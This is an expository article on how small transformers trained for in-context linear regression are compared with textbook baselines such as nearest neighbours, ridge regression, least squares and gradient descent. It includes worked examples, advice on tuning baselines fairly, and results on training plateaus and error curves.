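# Benchmarking in-context learners against nearest-neighbour, ridge regression and gradient-descent baselines

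## What an in-context learner is and why it is compared with textbook estimators

A model learns in context when it predicts the output for a new input from examples in its prompt, without changing its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The term "in-context learning" became common with large language models, which can often continue a pattern after a few instances. Since 2022, researchers have also studied this ability in a simpler setting, where they give a small neural network pairs of numbers instead of words and compare its predictions with those of standard statistical methods given the same pairs. These methods, called baselines, are usually nearest neighbours, least squares, ridge regression, the Lasso and gradient descent. Researchers make the comparison to find out what the network computes as well as how accurate it is.

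### Transformers, attention and the few-shot prompt

Nearly all the networks in this literature are transformers, which Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues introduced for machine translation in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). A transformer takes in a sequence of vectors (lists of numbers), one per position. In a language model, each vector represents a word or part of a word; in a regression experiment, it can hold an input or a label directly. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step moves information between positions, and then a small feed-forward network transforms each position's vector separately. In models that predict the next item of a sequence, each position can receive information only from itself and earlier positions. The model computes its prediction from the last layer's vector at the final position.

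Attention is a weighted average whose weights depend on the contents of the sequence. The layer computes three vectors from the vector at each position, which Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, describes as a request, an address and some stored content. (The usual names are query, key and value, but "query" has a different meaning in the rest of this subject.) The layer scores the request from one position against the addresses of all the positions available to it. The softmax function turns these scores into positive weights that sum to 1, and the output is the weighted sum of the contents. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so if the contents are the numbers 10, 20 and 40, the output is about 15.1. A layer usually computes several such averages in parallel, each with its own way of computing requests, addresses and contents. Because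 the scores depend on the vectors in the sequence, a new prompt produces new averages even though the network's own weights stay the same.

The standard account of in-context learning in language models comes from *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which presented OpenAI's GPT-3. Its few-shot prompts consisted of some worked examples, typically 10 to 100, followed by an unfinished one for the model to complete. *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (Garg, Tsipras and colleagues, 2022) gives a short example, "maison → house, chat → cat, chien →". A model that continues with "dog" has translated a French word with no instruction to translate and no training step on these pairs. Brown and colleagues describe two nested loops. The outer loop is training, which changes the weights over a very large number of sequences. The inner loop, which they call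 in-context learning, takes place within a single pass over one sequence and changes only the intermediate vectors.

It is less clear whether "learning" is the right word. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes the ability, at a general level, as a form of pattern completion. Nothing in "maison → house, chat → cat" implies that "chien" means "dog". The model must already have that fact from training, and the two pairs only narrow down which of many possible continuations is wanted. Brown and colleagues listed as a limitation of their work that they could not tell whether GPT-3 learned new tasks from the prompt or recognised tasks from its training. They thought the answer might vary by task, since translation clearly had to come from training, while using a newly defined nonsense word looked more like something learned on the spot. The training data made the question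 hard to settle. For instance, they found 132 puzzles from one test set of pronoun puzzles in GPT-3's training text, in a different format.

### The formal definition

Garg and colleagues made the question tractable by replacing words with functions. A function class is a set of functions, such as all linear functions of d numbers. A task is one function f from the class, and this one function generates every label in a prompt. For linear functions a task amounts to a weight vector w: each input x is a list of d numbers, and its label y is the sum of those numbers, each multiplied by the matching entry of w. The prompt is the sequence

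x₁, f(x₁), x₂, f(x₂), …, xₖ, f(xₖ), x_query

with k examples and then the query, the last input, whose label the model must predict. In the French prompt the task is translation into English, k is 2 and the query is "chien".

The definition also needs two probability distributions: D_F, from which tasks come, and D_X, from which inputs come. To make a prompt P, one draws a function f from D_F, draws the k example inputs and the query independently from D_X, and computes the labels. A model M then in-context learns the function class up to ε, with respect to D_F and D_X, if

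E_P [ ℓ( M(P), f(x_query) ) ] ≤ ε.

Here M(P) is the model's prediction, ℓ is a measure of error such as the squared difference, and E_P is the average over the random draws that produce a prompt. The inequality means that the model's average error on tasks and inputs from the stated distributions is at most ε.

The bound applies to an average, so a model can satisfy it and still do badly on functions that D_F rarely produces. It also holds only for the named distributions, so the same model may fail on inputs drawn from elsewhere. The criterion does not specify how M makes its predictions, so a very large table of stored answers or a few lines of code could meet it. Garg and colleagues stress that the property belongs to the model alone, regardless of how it was trained.

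This last feature makes textbook estimators a natural comparison. Zhang, Frei and Bartlett (2023), in *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context*, observe that one can regard ordinary least squares as an in-context learner for linear functions, since it too takes a set of labelled examples and a new input and returns a prediction. Mathematicians derived least squares, whereas a transformer's procedure, whatever it is, results from optimisation over a great many training prompts. Zhang and colleagues also use a somewhat different definition, which requires the average error to come within any chosen margin of a floor η once the prompt contains enough examples. The floor allows for a model too limited to represent the functions in the class, and for labels that no such model could predict perfectly.

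### Why linear regression became the test case

Neither definition specifies how small the error must be, so judging a model requires knowing the best attainable error for each number of examples. Suppose the functions are linear in 20 dimensions, and every entry of the inputs and the weight vector is drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. An average squared error of 1 is much lower than the 20 obtained by always predicting zero, but it is poor after 20 noiseless examples, which almost always determine the weight vector exactly and so allow a competent method to predict without error. The same error after only 5 examples would be a much better result.

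Zhao considers linear regression a useful test bed because statisticians can calculate the best possible predictor for it, which nobody can do for translation. Once the distributions of tasks, inputs and noise are fixed, the predictor with the lowest expected error is called the Bayes-optimal predictor, and in the standard Gaussian set-up it has an exact formula. Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, note that when training uses only a finite list of weight vectors, each defining a task, one can write down both the best predictor for the tasks on that list and the best predictor for the whole distribution the list came from. An experimenter can therefore calculate both in advance and measure how far a trained model is from ideal recall of the training tasks and from an ideal solution for new tasks.

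Control over the data matters just as much. The experimenter generates every prompt, so the training data is fully known and new weight vectors are easy to draw. The doubt about the pronoun puzzles therefore doesn't apply here. Linear regression also involves no word meanings that could give an answer away. *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* (2022) therefore uses linear regression as a "prototypical problem" for testing whether transformers implement standard learning algorithms.

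This control requires studying models that differ from the systems that prompted the question. Most are small transformers trained from scratch on numbers, not language models. GPT-3 has 175 billion adjustable weights, while the main model of Garg and colleagues has 9.5 million and was trained without any text. These experiments can show what a transformer can learn when it is trained on such prompts, but whether a model trained on ordinary text learns the same thing has to be tested separately.

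### Four explanations of a good prediction

Suppose a trained model predicts accurately on prompts from this set-up. There are at least four accounts of what it might be doing.

The model might store traces of its training prompts in its weights and answer a test prompt with the label from a similar stored prompt. It might instead store a collection of weight vectors from its training tasks. It would then use the examples in the test prompt to find the vector that fits best, or a blend of several that fit well, and apply it to the query.

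A third possibility is that the model might average the labels of similar examples, giving more weight to those whose inputs are closer to the query, without using stored cases from training. Finally, it might compute a general solution by inferring the underlying function from the examples, using a procedure that would work equally well for any other function in the class. *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* proposes a version of this idea in which the transformer encodes a smaller model in its intermediate vectors and updates it as more examples appear.

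Recalling prompts, recalling tasks and averaging over neighbours all fit a lookup account of in-context learning, in which the model succeeds by retrieving and blending stored or nearby cases, without using a general solution.

The lookup account is plausible because attention is already a weighted average. If the values being averaged are labels and the scores measure similarity to the query, a single attention step is a nearest-neighbour rule with smooth weights instead of a hard cutoff. *Understanding In-Context Learning on Structured Manifolds* (2025) proves that a transformer can exactly reproduce one such rule, a kernel smoother. *One-Layer Transformers Provably Learn In-Context K-Nearest Neighbor Prediction* (2026) analyses a single layer that picks out the nearest examples one by one and adds up their labels. For stored tasks, *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in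 transformers* (2026) describes circuits that identify a process from training and retrieve an internal representation of it. The architecture allows all of these mechanisms, but showing which one a given model uses takes further evidence.

A low error does not supply that evidence, because a model can achieve it by recalling tasks from training. If training used a fixed list of weight vectors and the test prompts use the same list, recall is the best strategy. Turnbull and Simon call generalisation in this situation "rather paradoxical", because the training objective favours a model that interprets every prompt as one of the listed tasks. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, therefore separate a memorising predictor, which assumes that the task comes from the training list, from a generalising predictor, which assumes that it comes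 from the whole distribution behind the list. Good performance on listed tasks does not rule out the memorising predictor.

New tasks are a better test, but only if they differ enough from the stored ones. In one dimension a task is a single slope, and 601 stored slopes, spaced 0.01 apart from −3 to 3, put every new slope in that range within 0.005 of a stored one. A model with these slopes stored would appear to solve unseen problems. The same spacing takes 361,201 stored vectors in two dimensions and 601 times as many with each further dimension, so how well the test distinguishes learning from memorisation depends heavily on the dimension d. Averaging over neighbours also benefits from low dimension, because when the examples are close to the query, their labels are nearly right for any smooth function.

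A prompt with few examples may also fit more than one weight vector. With d = 2 and a single example with input (1, 1) and label 2, the weight vectors (1, 1), (2, 0) and (0, 2) all reproduce the label exactly, yet they predict 1, 2 and 0 for the query (1, 0). Zhao points out that a finite prompt seldom identifies the task by itself, and that the choice among the candidates depends on assumptions the model learned in training. This ambiguity is useful for comparing methods. Given plenty of noiseless examples, every sound method of fitting a linear function arrives at the same weight vector, so we cannot distinguish the methods by their predictions. The informative prompts are those on which the methods disagree, because there we can check which method the model's predictions match.

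## Choosing the baselines, with a worked example

Some baselines are included because they are optimal, so their error is the lowest a model can achieve. Others are included because they take little compute, and a model that only matched them would have learned something much simpler than regression. Gradient descent also serves as a candidate description of what the network does internally.

One small prompt is enough to show how the methods differ. It has d = 2 and k = 2, the true weight vector is w = (2, −1), and the labels contain no noise:

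x₁ = (1, 0), y₁ = 2; x₂ = (1, 1), y₂ = 1; x_query = (0, 1).

The correct answer is −1. In the formulas below, X is the matrix whose rows are the example inputs, y is the list of labels, Xᵀ is X with rows and columns exchanged, and ŵ is an estimate of w, so the prediction is ŵ·x_query. Xᵀy and XᵀX appear repeatedly. Xᵀy is the sum of the inputs, each multiplied by its label, which here is 2·(1, 0) + 1·(1, 1) = (3, 1). XᵀX depends on how long the inputs are and how much they overlap, and here it is the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 1).

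### Zero, neighbours and averages

The zero predictor returns 0 for every query, which requires no computation, and its error sets the scale for the other methods. When inputs and weights have standard normal entries, its expected squared error is d, so dividing every method's squared error by d gives the zero predictor a score of 1. Garg and colleagues plot this normalised squared error. A method that scores above 1 does worse than ignoring the prompt and always predicting 0.

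The n-nearest-neighbour rule averages the labels of the n examples closest to the query:

ŷ = (1/n) Σ yᵢ, summed over the n nearest examples.

If the prompt has fewer than n examples, Garg and colleagues average all of them, and with no examples they predict 0. They included the nearest-neighbour rule because attention might encode it more easily than least squares. The rule needs k distances, which take about kd multiplications. *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* uses n = 3 in two versions, one that weights the neighbours equally and one that weights each by the inverse of its squared distance from the query.

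In the worked prompt, the query lies at distance 1 from x₂ and √2 from x₁. Using only the nearest neighbour therefore gives 1, and averaging both labels gives 1.5. With distance weights of 1 and ½, the answer is (1·1 + ½·2)/1.5, or about 1.33. All three are far from −1. No other positive weights could produce −1 either, because a weighted average of the labels always lies between the smallest and the largest.

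The averaging estimator does produce a weight vector:

ŵ = (1/k) Σ xᵢyᵢ = Xᵀy/k.

This estimator works because a noiseless label is yᵢ = xᵢ·w, so xᵢyᵢ = xᵢxᵢᵀw. For standard normal inputs, xᵢxᵢᵀ averages to the identity matrix, so ŵ approaches w as the number of examples grows. Garg and colleagues chose this estimator because it doesn't require inverting a matrix and so might be easier for a model to encode. In the worked example, it gives ŵ = (1.5, 0.5) and predicts 0.5.

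It also improves slowly as examples are added. For noiseless labels and standard normal inputs, its expected normalised error is (d + 1)/k. In 20 dimensions, it beats the zero predictor only when the prompt has more than 21 examples, and its error at 40 examples is still 0.53, although 20 examples are enough to determine w exactly.

### Least squares and ridge regression

Least squares chooses the w that minimises Σ(w·xᵢ − yᵢ)². When the examples cover all d directions, the solution is

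ŵ = (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy.

With fewer than d examples, XᵀX has no inverse, and infinitely many weight vectors fit the labels perfectly. In this case Garg and colleagues use the Moore–Penrose pseudoinverse X⁺, as do Hill, Eyre and Creager (2025) in *Transformers Don’t In-Context Learn Least Squares Regression*. The formula ŵ = X⁺y works whether or not XᵀX has an inverse. When many weight vectors fit, it gives the shortest one, which is zero in every direction the examples don't cover. Given only the first example of the worked prompt, it returns (2, 0) and predicts 0 for the query. With both examples it recovers (2, −1) and predicts −1. To give least squares the same examples as the transformer, Hill and colleagues refit it on the first i examples before predicting the label of the next input.

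Forming XᵀX takes about kd² multiplications, and inverting it takes on the order of d³. For k = 40 and d = 20, that means 16,000 and roughly 8,000, compared with 800 for the averaging estimator. The difference is negligible for a computer but might matter for a small network. In the constructions of *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, a step of gradient descent needs internal vectors of length proportional to d, while updating a ridge solution with one new example needs vectors of length proportional to d².

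Ridge regression adds a penalty of λ times the squared length of w to the squared error, and its solution is

ŵ = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀy,

where I is the identity matrix. The inverse exists for every λ above zero, even when k is smaller than d. (The Lasso penalises absolute weights instead, has no such formula, and matters mainly when most of the true weights are zero.) For the worked prompt and λ = 1, the matrix to invert has rows (3, 1) and (1, 2). Its inverse is one fifth of the matrix with rows (2, −1) and (−1, 3), so ŵ = (1, 0) and the prediction is 0.

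For a general λ, the prediction for this prompt is (λ − 1)/(λ² + 3λ + 1). It rises from −1 at λ = 0 to −0.41 at λ = 0.25 and 0 at λ = 1, then becomes slightly positive before falling back towards 0. When λ is very large, ŵ is close to Xᵀy/λ, which points in the same direction as the averaging estimator but is much shorter. Ridge regression therefore ranges from least squares at λ = 0 to the zero predictor as λ goes to infinity.

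### Why ridge regression is optimal for Gaussian tasks

One member of this family is the Bayes-optimal predictor when each entry of w comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance τ², and each label is yᵢ = w·xᵢ + εᵢ, where the noise εᵢ is normal with mean 0 and variance σ².

The first concerns squared error in general. If we predict an uncertain quantity with a single number c, the expected squared error equals the quantity's variance plus the squared distance between c and the quantity's mean. The variance doesn't depend on c, so the best c is the mean. The best prediction is therefore the average label for the query, taken over all the weight vectors that remain possible given the examples.

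The second step finds that average. By Bayes' rule, the probability density of w after seeing the examples (the posterior) is proportional to the prior density times the likelihood of the labels:

p(w | X, y) ∝ exp(−|y − Xw|²/2σ²) · exp(−|w|²/2τ²).

Taking the negative logarithm and multiplying by 2σ² leaves, apart from a constant,

|y − Xw|² + (σ²/τ²)|w|².

Ridge regression minimises this quantity, with λ = σ²/τ², so its solution ŵ is the peak of the posterior. Because the exponent is quadratic in w, the posterior is a normal distribution, and its peak is also its mean. The label is linear in w, so ŵ·x_query is the posterior mean of the label, and no other predictor, linear or not, has a lower expected squared error. The argument holds for any distribution of inputs, provided that the inputs are independent of w.

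As the noise vanishes, λ goes to 0 and ridge regression becomes least squares, even when k is smaller than d. The singular value decomposition splits the inputs into perpendicular directions, each with a singular value s that measures how strongly the examples cover it. Least squares multiplies the label information in a direction by 1/s when s is positive, and ridge regression multiplies it by s/(s² + λ). As λ shrinks, the ridge factor tends to 1/s where s is positive and stays 0 where s is 0, so ridge regression converges to the pseudoinverse solution.

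The shortest solution is also the mean of the Bayesian posterior. When labels are noiseless, only weight vectors that fit them exactly remain possible. The prior is symmetric around zero in the directions that the examples leave open, so the mean in those directions is zero. After the first example of the worked prompt, w must have the form (2, anything), and the mean of those possibilities is (2, 0). *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* therefore treats a match with least squares on noiseless prompts as the limiting case of a match with the Bayes-optimal predictor.

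Which predictor is optimal depends on the assumed distributions. In the worked prompt, λ = 1 would be correct if the noise variance equalled the prior variance. The optimal prediction would then be 0, and w·x_query would have a remaining variance of 0.6. If the labels had no noise, the optimal prediction for the same prompt would be −1. *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* (2026) and *Dendritic In-Context Learning in a Single-Layer Spiking Neural Network* (2026) both use a prior variance of 1. The first sets σ² = 0.25 and the second sets σ = 0.1, so the correct penalties are 0.25 and 0.01.

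The dendritic study measures a network of spiking units against such a ceiling, the ridge predictor. On prompts with k = 2d examples, the network falls a steady 17 to 18% short for d between 10 and 40. A transformer on the same task falls only about 1% short at d = 25. A raw score would have combined these shortfalls with error that no method can remove.

The prior also has to be right. For tasks from a finite training list, the best predictor, known as dMMSE, averages the listed weight vectors, weighting each by its probability given the examples. *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* uses both dMMSE and ridge regression as baselines. Hill and colleagues include a Bayesian baseline that averages the predictions of m weight vectors drawn at random from the Gaussian posterior. With the correct variances, this approximates ridge regression, but its expected squared error against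 the noiseless label is 1 + 1/m times as large.

### Gradient descent after one step and after many

Least squares and ridge regression jump straight to their solutions. Gradient descent approaches one gradually, which Zhao describes as the approximation available with finite computation. von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, average the loss over the examples and halve it:

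L(w) = (1/2k) Σ(w·xᵢ − yᵢ)².

One step with learning rate η then changes w to

w − (η/k)Xᵀ(Xw − y).

Starting from w = 0 with η = 1, the first gradient descent step gives Xᵀy/k, which is the averaging estimator, so these two baselines are the same method. In the worked prompt, both give w = (1.5, 0.5) and a prediction of 0.5.

At the second step, the current weights predict 1.5 and 2 for the two examples, whose labels are 2 and 1. The errors are −0.5 and 1, so the gradient is half of [−0.5·(1, 0) + 1·(1, 1)], which is (0.25, 0.5). Subtracting this from the weights gives ŵ = (1.25, 0) and a prediction of 0.

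Further steps approach the least-squares answer slowly. The prediction is −0.13 after three steps, −0.81 after ten and −0.98 after twenty. The two inputs are 45 degrees apart, so the loss is much flatter in one direction than in the other, and each step removes only 19% of the error in the flat direction. Newton's method and other variants that correct for curvature need fewer steps. Each step of plain gradient descent takes about 2kd multiplications, so ten steps at k = 40 and d = 20 take as many as forming XᵀX.

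A learning rate is hard to interpret without its loss function. Hill and colleagues use the summed squared error, without averaging over examples or multiplying by ½. On that loss, a rate of 1 moves the weights for the worked prompt from zero to (6, 2) and then to (−16, −12), giving predictions of 2 and −12, and the iteration never converges. Reproducing the steps above would require a rate of 1/(2k), which is ¼ here. With a fixed rate, a summed loss also produces longer steps as the prompt grows, so a rate that works for 5 examples may cause divergence with 40.

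The starting point is also part of the gradient-descent baseline. Hill and colleagues start from a random normal vector. When k is smaller than d, the gradient never changes w in directions that the examples do not cover, so w keeps its random starting values there however many steps are run. If the starting vector has the same distribution as the true weights, the expected squared error on noiseless labels ends up twice that of minimum-norm least squares, which sets w to zero in those directions.

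*What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* adds a version of gradient descent that makes one pass through the prompt and takes a step after each example. It is the only baseline here whose prediction depends on the order of the examples. If each step subtracts the full error times the input, the worked prompt gives weights of (1, −1) and a prediction of −1. Swapping the examples gives weights of (2, 1) and a prediction of 1. The first prediction is correct only by luck, since its weights are wrong.

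### What one query can separate

The table collects the predictions for the original query and for a second one, (−1, 0), whose correct label is −2.

| Method | ŵ | Query (0, 1) | Query (−1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero predictor | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| One nearest neighbour | none | 1 | 2 |
| Both neighbours, uniform | none | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Both neighbours, distance-weighted | none | 1.33 | 1.56 |
| Averaging estimator, or one gradient step at rate 1 | (1.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | −1.5 |
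| Two gradient steps at rate 1 | (1.25, 0) | 0 | −1.25 |
| Ridge regression, λ = 1 | (1, 0) | 0 | −1 |
| Least squares | (2, −1) | −1 | −2 |

Suppose a trained model answers 0 to the first query, (0, 1). Ridge regression, two steps of gradient descent and the zero predictor all predict 0 there, so the answer does not show which of them the model matches. Their weight vectors differ only in the first entry, and the prediction at (0, 1) depends only on the second. At (−1, 0), all eight rows give different predictions. A single query measures a linear predictor along only one direction, so recovering its whole weight vector takes d queries in linearly independent directions, with the examples held fixed.

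Ridge regression and two-step gradient descent agree here partly by coincidence, but the two methods are similar in general. Penalizing the length of the weight vector and stopping descent early both leave the estimate short of the least-squares solution, especially in directions that the examples cover weakly. With λ = 0.25, ridge regression predicts −0.41 for the first query, and five gradient steps predict −0.44. Experimenters can often bring the two methods close together by choosing λ and the number of steps, so they have to report how they set both.

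### Choosing the settings fairly

The neighbour rule needs a value of n, ridge regression needs λ, and gradient descent needs a learning rate and a number of steps. Poor choices raise the baseline's error and make the model look better by comparison. For a single gradient step from zero on noiseless Gaussian prompts, a learning rate of 1 on the averaged and halved loss gives a normalised error of (d + 1)/k, the same as the averaging estimator. The best rate, k/(k + d + 1), changes only the length of the estimate, not its direction, and lowers the error to (d + 1)/(k + d + 1). With d = 20 and k = 20, the error is 0.51 for the tuned step and 1.05 for the untuned one, which is worse than predicting zero.

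Hagiwara (2026), in *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task*, reports how sharply a result can depend on the learning rate. The task is to fit a straight line to 50 noisy points, and the target is the least-squares prediction, not the true label. The best of ten trained transformers has an average squared error of 0.000058. Gradient descent on the slope, starting from zero, has the following errors:

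| Learning rate | One step | Four steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.0808 | 0.000425 |
| 0.45 | 0.0504 | 0.000130 |
| 0.50 | 0.0426 | 0.000061 |
| 0.55 | 0.0575 | 0.000309 |
| 0.60 | 0.0951 | 0.002125 |

Four steps of gradient descent at rate 0.5 do as well as the transformer. At 0.6, four steps do about 37 times worse, so someone who tried only that rate would conclude that the transformer easily beats gradient descent. Whether the loss is summed or averaged also matters. Hagiwara's printed update sums over all 50 points, which at rate 0.5 would multiply the error in the slope by about −24 at every step. The reported errors instead fit a loss averaged over the points.

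Research on optimizers, the algorithms that train neural networks, has had the same problem for longer. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) re-examined optimizers said to train language models up to twice as fast as AdamW, the standard choice. It found that tuning only the learning rate in a widely copied AdamW recipe for a small model could make training twice as fast. No rival was more than 1.4 times as fast as a well-tuned AdamW, and at the largest model size tested, the speedup was about 1.1 times.

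Giving every method identical settings can still favour one of them. Wen and colleagues found that Lion, another optimizer, works best with a weight decay (a penalty on large weights) of about 0.6, while AdamW works best with about 0.1. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026) recommends comparable tuning budgets instead, and warns that tuning a new method extensively while leaving the old one at its default settings biases the comparison. *Optimizers for Diffusion Models* (2026) gives each optimizer the same number of tuning trials on a given dataset. When the best value lay at the edge of the search range, the experimenters widened the range and searched again, though ten of the selected values are still at an edge.

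For regression baselines, the equivalent takes little compute. One can try a range of values for n and η on a set of tuning prompts, widen the range if the best value is at its edge, and measure the error on fresh prompts. The best values of both change with the number of examples, so a setting chosen at one prompt length may be poor at another. Garg and colleagues, for example, chose the Lasso's penalty at only one length, 10 examples. Ridge regression needs no search when the experimenter knows the two variances, because λ = σ²/τ² is correct at every prompt length.

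Some studies don't tune every baseline setting. In its noiseless comparisons, *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* fixes n at 3 and tries rates of 0.01 and 0.02 for a single gradient step on the summed loss. For d = 8 and k = 8, a step from zero at those rates has an expected normalised error of 0.73 and 0.58, and the best possible rate would give 0.53. The gradient-descent baseline is therefore somewhat weak, but even with the best rate it would do worse than least squares, which has zero error with those 8 examples.

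von Oswald and colleagues set their learning rate by a line search over 10,000 tasks and then compared the methods on 10,000 validation tasks. They chose the rate that minimised prediction error, not the one that brought gradient descent closest to the transformer, so the tuning did not build in the agreement they were testing for. The tuned rate holds only for inputs like those used to find it. They had drawn inputs between −1 and 1, and on wider ranges their gradient-descent baseline deteriorated quickly. Doubling every input multiplies XᵀX by four, so the best rate falls to a quarter of its former value. Under a distribution shift, an experimenter can keep the old rate, which puts the baseline in the same position as a model with fixed weights, or retune it to see the best that gradient descent could do on the new inputs.

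## Training the model and reading error against prompt length

Comparing a transformer with these baselines requires training it on prompts whose best attainable error is known. Many studies of in-context regression use the training procedure of Garg and colleagues, or a close variant.

### The training protocol

For their main model, Garg and colleagues set d = 20 and repeated the first four of these steps 500,000 times:

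1. Draw a weight vector w and 41 inputs, with every entry from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and label each input x with w·x. Do this 64 times, with a new w each time, to make a batch of 64 prompts.
2. Pad each label with zeros to length 20, then turn every input and padded label into a vector of 256 numbers with a learned linear map.
3. Pass the sequence through a transformer of the same design as GPT-2, an earlier OpenAI language model, with 12 layers, 8 attention heads per layer and 9.5 million weights. At each input's position, convert the final vector into a single number, the predicted label.
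4. Average the squared errors over all positions and prompts, and adjust the weights slightly to reduce that average, using the Adam optimizer with a learning rate of 0.0001.
5. After training, measure the error on 1,280 new prompts.

The loss for one prompt is

(1/41) Σ ( M(Pⁱ) − w·xᵢ₊₁ )², summed over i = 0, 1, …, 40,

where Pⁱ consists of the first i examples and the next input. Each position receives information only from earlier ones, so a single pass gives 41 predictions, based on 0 to 40 examples. Ahuja and Lopez-Paz (2023), in *A Closer Look at In-Context Learning under Distribution Shifts*, prove that the predictor with the lowest total loss is also the best one at each prompt length, which here is minimum-norm least squares. A flexible enough model therefore doesn't have to sacrifice accuracy on long prompts to do well on short ones.

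The model trained on 32 million prompts, none of them repeated, so Garg and colleagues did not need dropout, a common safeguard against overfitting. Training took about seven hours on one graphics card.

### The curriculum and the plateau

Garg and colleagues used a curriculum that started with simpler prompts than those in the list. They first set all but the first 5 coordinates of every input to zero and used only 11 inputs per prompt. Every 2,000 steps they allowed one more coordinate to be nonzero and added two inputs, so prompts reached full size after 30,000 steps, or 6% of the run. *Probing In-Context Learning* (2025) applies the same schedule to other function classes.

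Without the curriculum, the loss stayed flat for a long time and then dropped sharply. This plateau was longer on average in higher dimensions, and its length varied widely between runs that differed only in their random seed. At d = 50, no run without a curriculum improved at all in 500,000 steps, whereas runs with one came close to the optimum. The architecture was the same, so the failure reflects the difficulty of training rather than a limit on what the network can represent.

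At d = 20, the curriculum often made training about four times faster, but models trained without it reached a similar error. *In-Context Learning through the Bayesian Prism* (2023) likewise reports that models trained without a curriculum reached the same optimum after longer training.

During the plateau, the model may already have learned the best answer that ignores the examples, which *Task Diversity Shortens the In-Context Learning Plateau* (Kim, Kwon and colleagues, 2024) defines as the function of the query alone with the lowest expected error. When the target functions' coefficients average zero, this answer is zero for every query, so a model that has learned it looks the same as one that has learned nothing. Kim and colleagues therefore trained a model on linear and quadratic functions whose coefficients had nonzero averages. During the plateau, its output closely matched the best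 answer that ignores the examples for the prompt's function class, so it could tell the two classes apart but had not yet inferred the particular function.

Training on several function classes at once shortened the plateau. A transformer trained only on linear regression with d = 10 needed 35,600 steps to escape the plateau, while one trained on linear regression and five other classes needed 1,900. Linear prompts made up a sixth of each batch in the mixed run, so the model escaped after seeing about 110 times fewer of them. Garg and colleagues had found almost no plateau at d = 10. Kim and colleagues used prompts with 120 inputs instead of 21, which may account for some of the difference. A plateau of 35,600 steps would also be easy to miss on a plot of 500,000 steps.

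Other work suggests that the network changes gradually before the loss drops. *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (2025) finds that attention patterns in transformers trained on tasks such as moving sums improve steadily before the loss suddenly falls. An abrupt drop does not require a deep network. For a single layer of softmax attention trained on in-context linear regression, *Training Dynamics of Multi-Head Softmax Attention for In-Context Learning* (2024) mathematically derives three phases: a warm-up, a rapid drop in loss and a slower convergence.

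### Model size and dimension

Garg and colleagues also trained models with 0.2 million parameters in 3 layers and 1.2 million in 6 layers, for dimensions from 10 to 50. They compared errors at k = 2d, where each problem has twice as many examples as unknown weights. With 40 examples at every dimension, even least squares would have an error of 0.2 at d = 50, so the comparison would mix the difficulty of the problem with the weakness of the model. At k = 2d, larger models had lower errors, and errors rose with the dimension.

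The type of network matters as well as its size. Ahuja and Lopez-Paz trained a network that processes each example separately, averages the results and combines that average with the query. This design suits the problem because the order of the examples doesn't affect the best answer, but none of the five depths they tried, from 4 to 26 layers, matched the transformer at d = 10. Naim, Fouilhé and Asher (2024) removed parts of the transformer in *Re-examining learning linear functions in context*. On functions of one variable, a 12-layer model without feed-forward networks did as well as the full version, while models without attention could not do the task.

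### The shape of the optimal curve

The main result of these experiments is a plot of normalised squared error against the number of examples k. The least-squares curve has a simple formula. With fewer examples than dimensions, the minimum-norm estimate keeps only the part of w that lies in the span of the example inputs (the set of all their weighted sums). Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019) explain in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* that this span covers a smaller share of the space as the dimension grows.

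Nakkiran (2019), in *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression*, calculates how much of w is missing. The k Gaussian inputs span a random k-dimensional subspace, which on average contains a fraction k/d of the squared length of w. The missing part therefore has an expected squared length of (1 − k/d)|w|². For a query with standard normal entries, this is also the expected squared error. Since |w|² averages d, dividing by d gives a normalised error of

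1 − k/d for k ≤ d, and 0 for k ≥ d.

For d = 20, the line starts at 1, falls by 0.05 with each example and reaches zero at k = 20. An error of 0.5 is therefore the best possible result with 10 examples but a poor one with 20. The formula also gives the lowest possible training loss. Averaged over 0 to 40 examples, the optimal normalised error is 0.256, so a training curve that levels off near 0.26 is close to optimal.

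The trained transformer performed about as well as least squares at every prompt length tested. Its error was 0.02 with 20 examples and 0.0006 with 40. The averaging estimator's expected error is about 50 times as large with 20 examples and about 900 times as large with 40.

Because w is random and independent of the inputs, the neighbour rule's expected normalised error is the squared distance from the query to the average of the chosen neighbours, divided by d. To reach 0.02 in 20 dimensions, that average must typically lie about 0.6 from the query, whereas two random inputs are about 6.3 apart. Twenty random examples will almost never include neighbours whose average is that close.

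The rule does much better in one dimension. In experiments by Naim and colleagues, averaging the three nearest labels gave a squared error of 0.03, compared with about 2 for always predicting zero.

### The error floor

The transformer and least squares appear to coincide on an axis from 0 to 1, because an error of 0.02 is 2% of the height and 0.0006 is too small to see. Ahuja and Lopez-Paz plot errors without dividing by d, on a linear axis that runs to 14 for d = 10. A normalised error of 0.02 would be 0.2 on that plot, or 1.4% of its height.

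A logarithmic axis makes the difference between the least squares and transformer error curves visible. After 20 examples, the error of least squares falls to the level of computer rounding, while the transformer's remains many orders of magnitude higher. Liu, Grogan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models*, studied this remaining error with prompts of 20 noiseless examples in 5 dimensions. Their best transformers reached a mean squared error of about 10⁻⁸, and increasing the depth from 32 to 64 layers made very little difference. Gradient descent kept improving until its error was about a million times smaller than the transformers', close to the limit of the number format.

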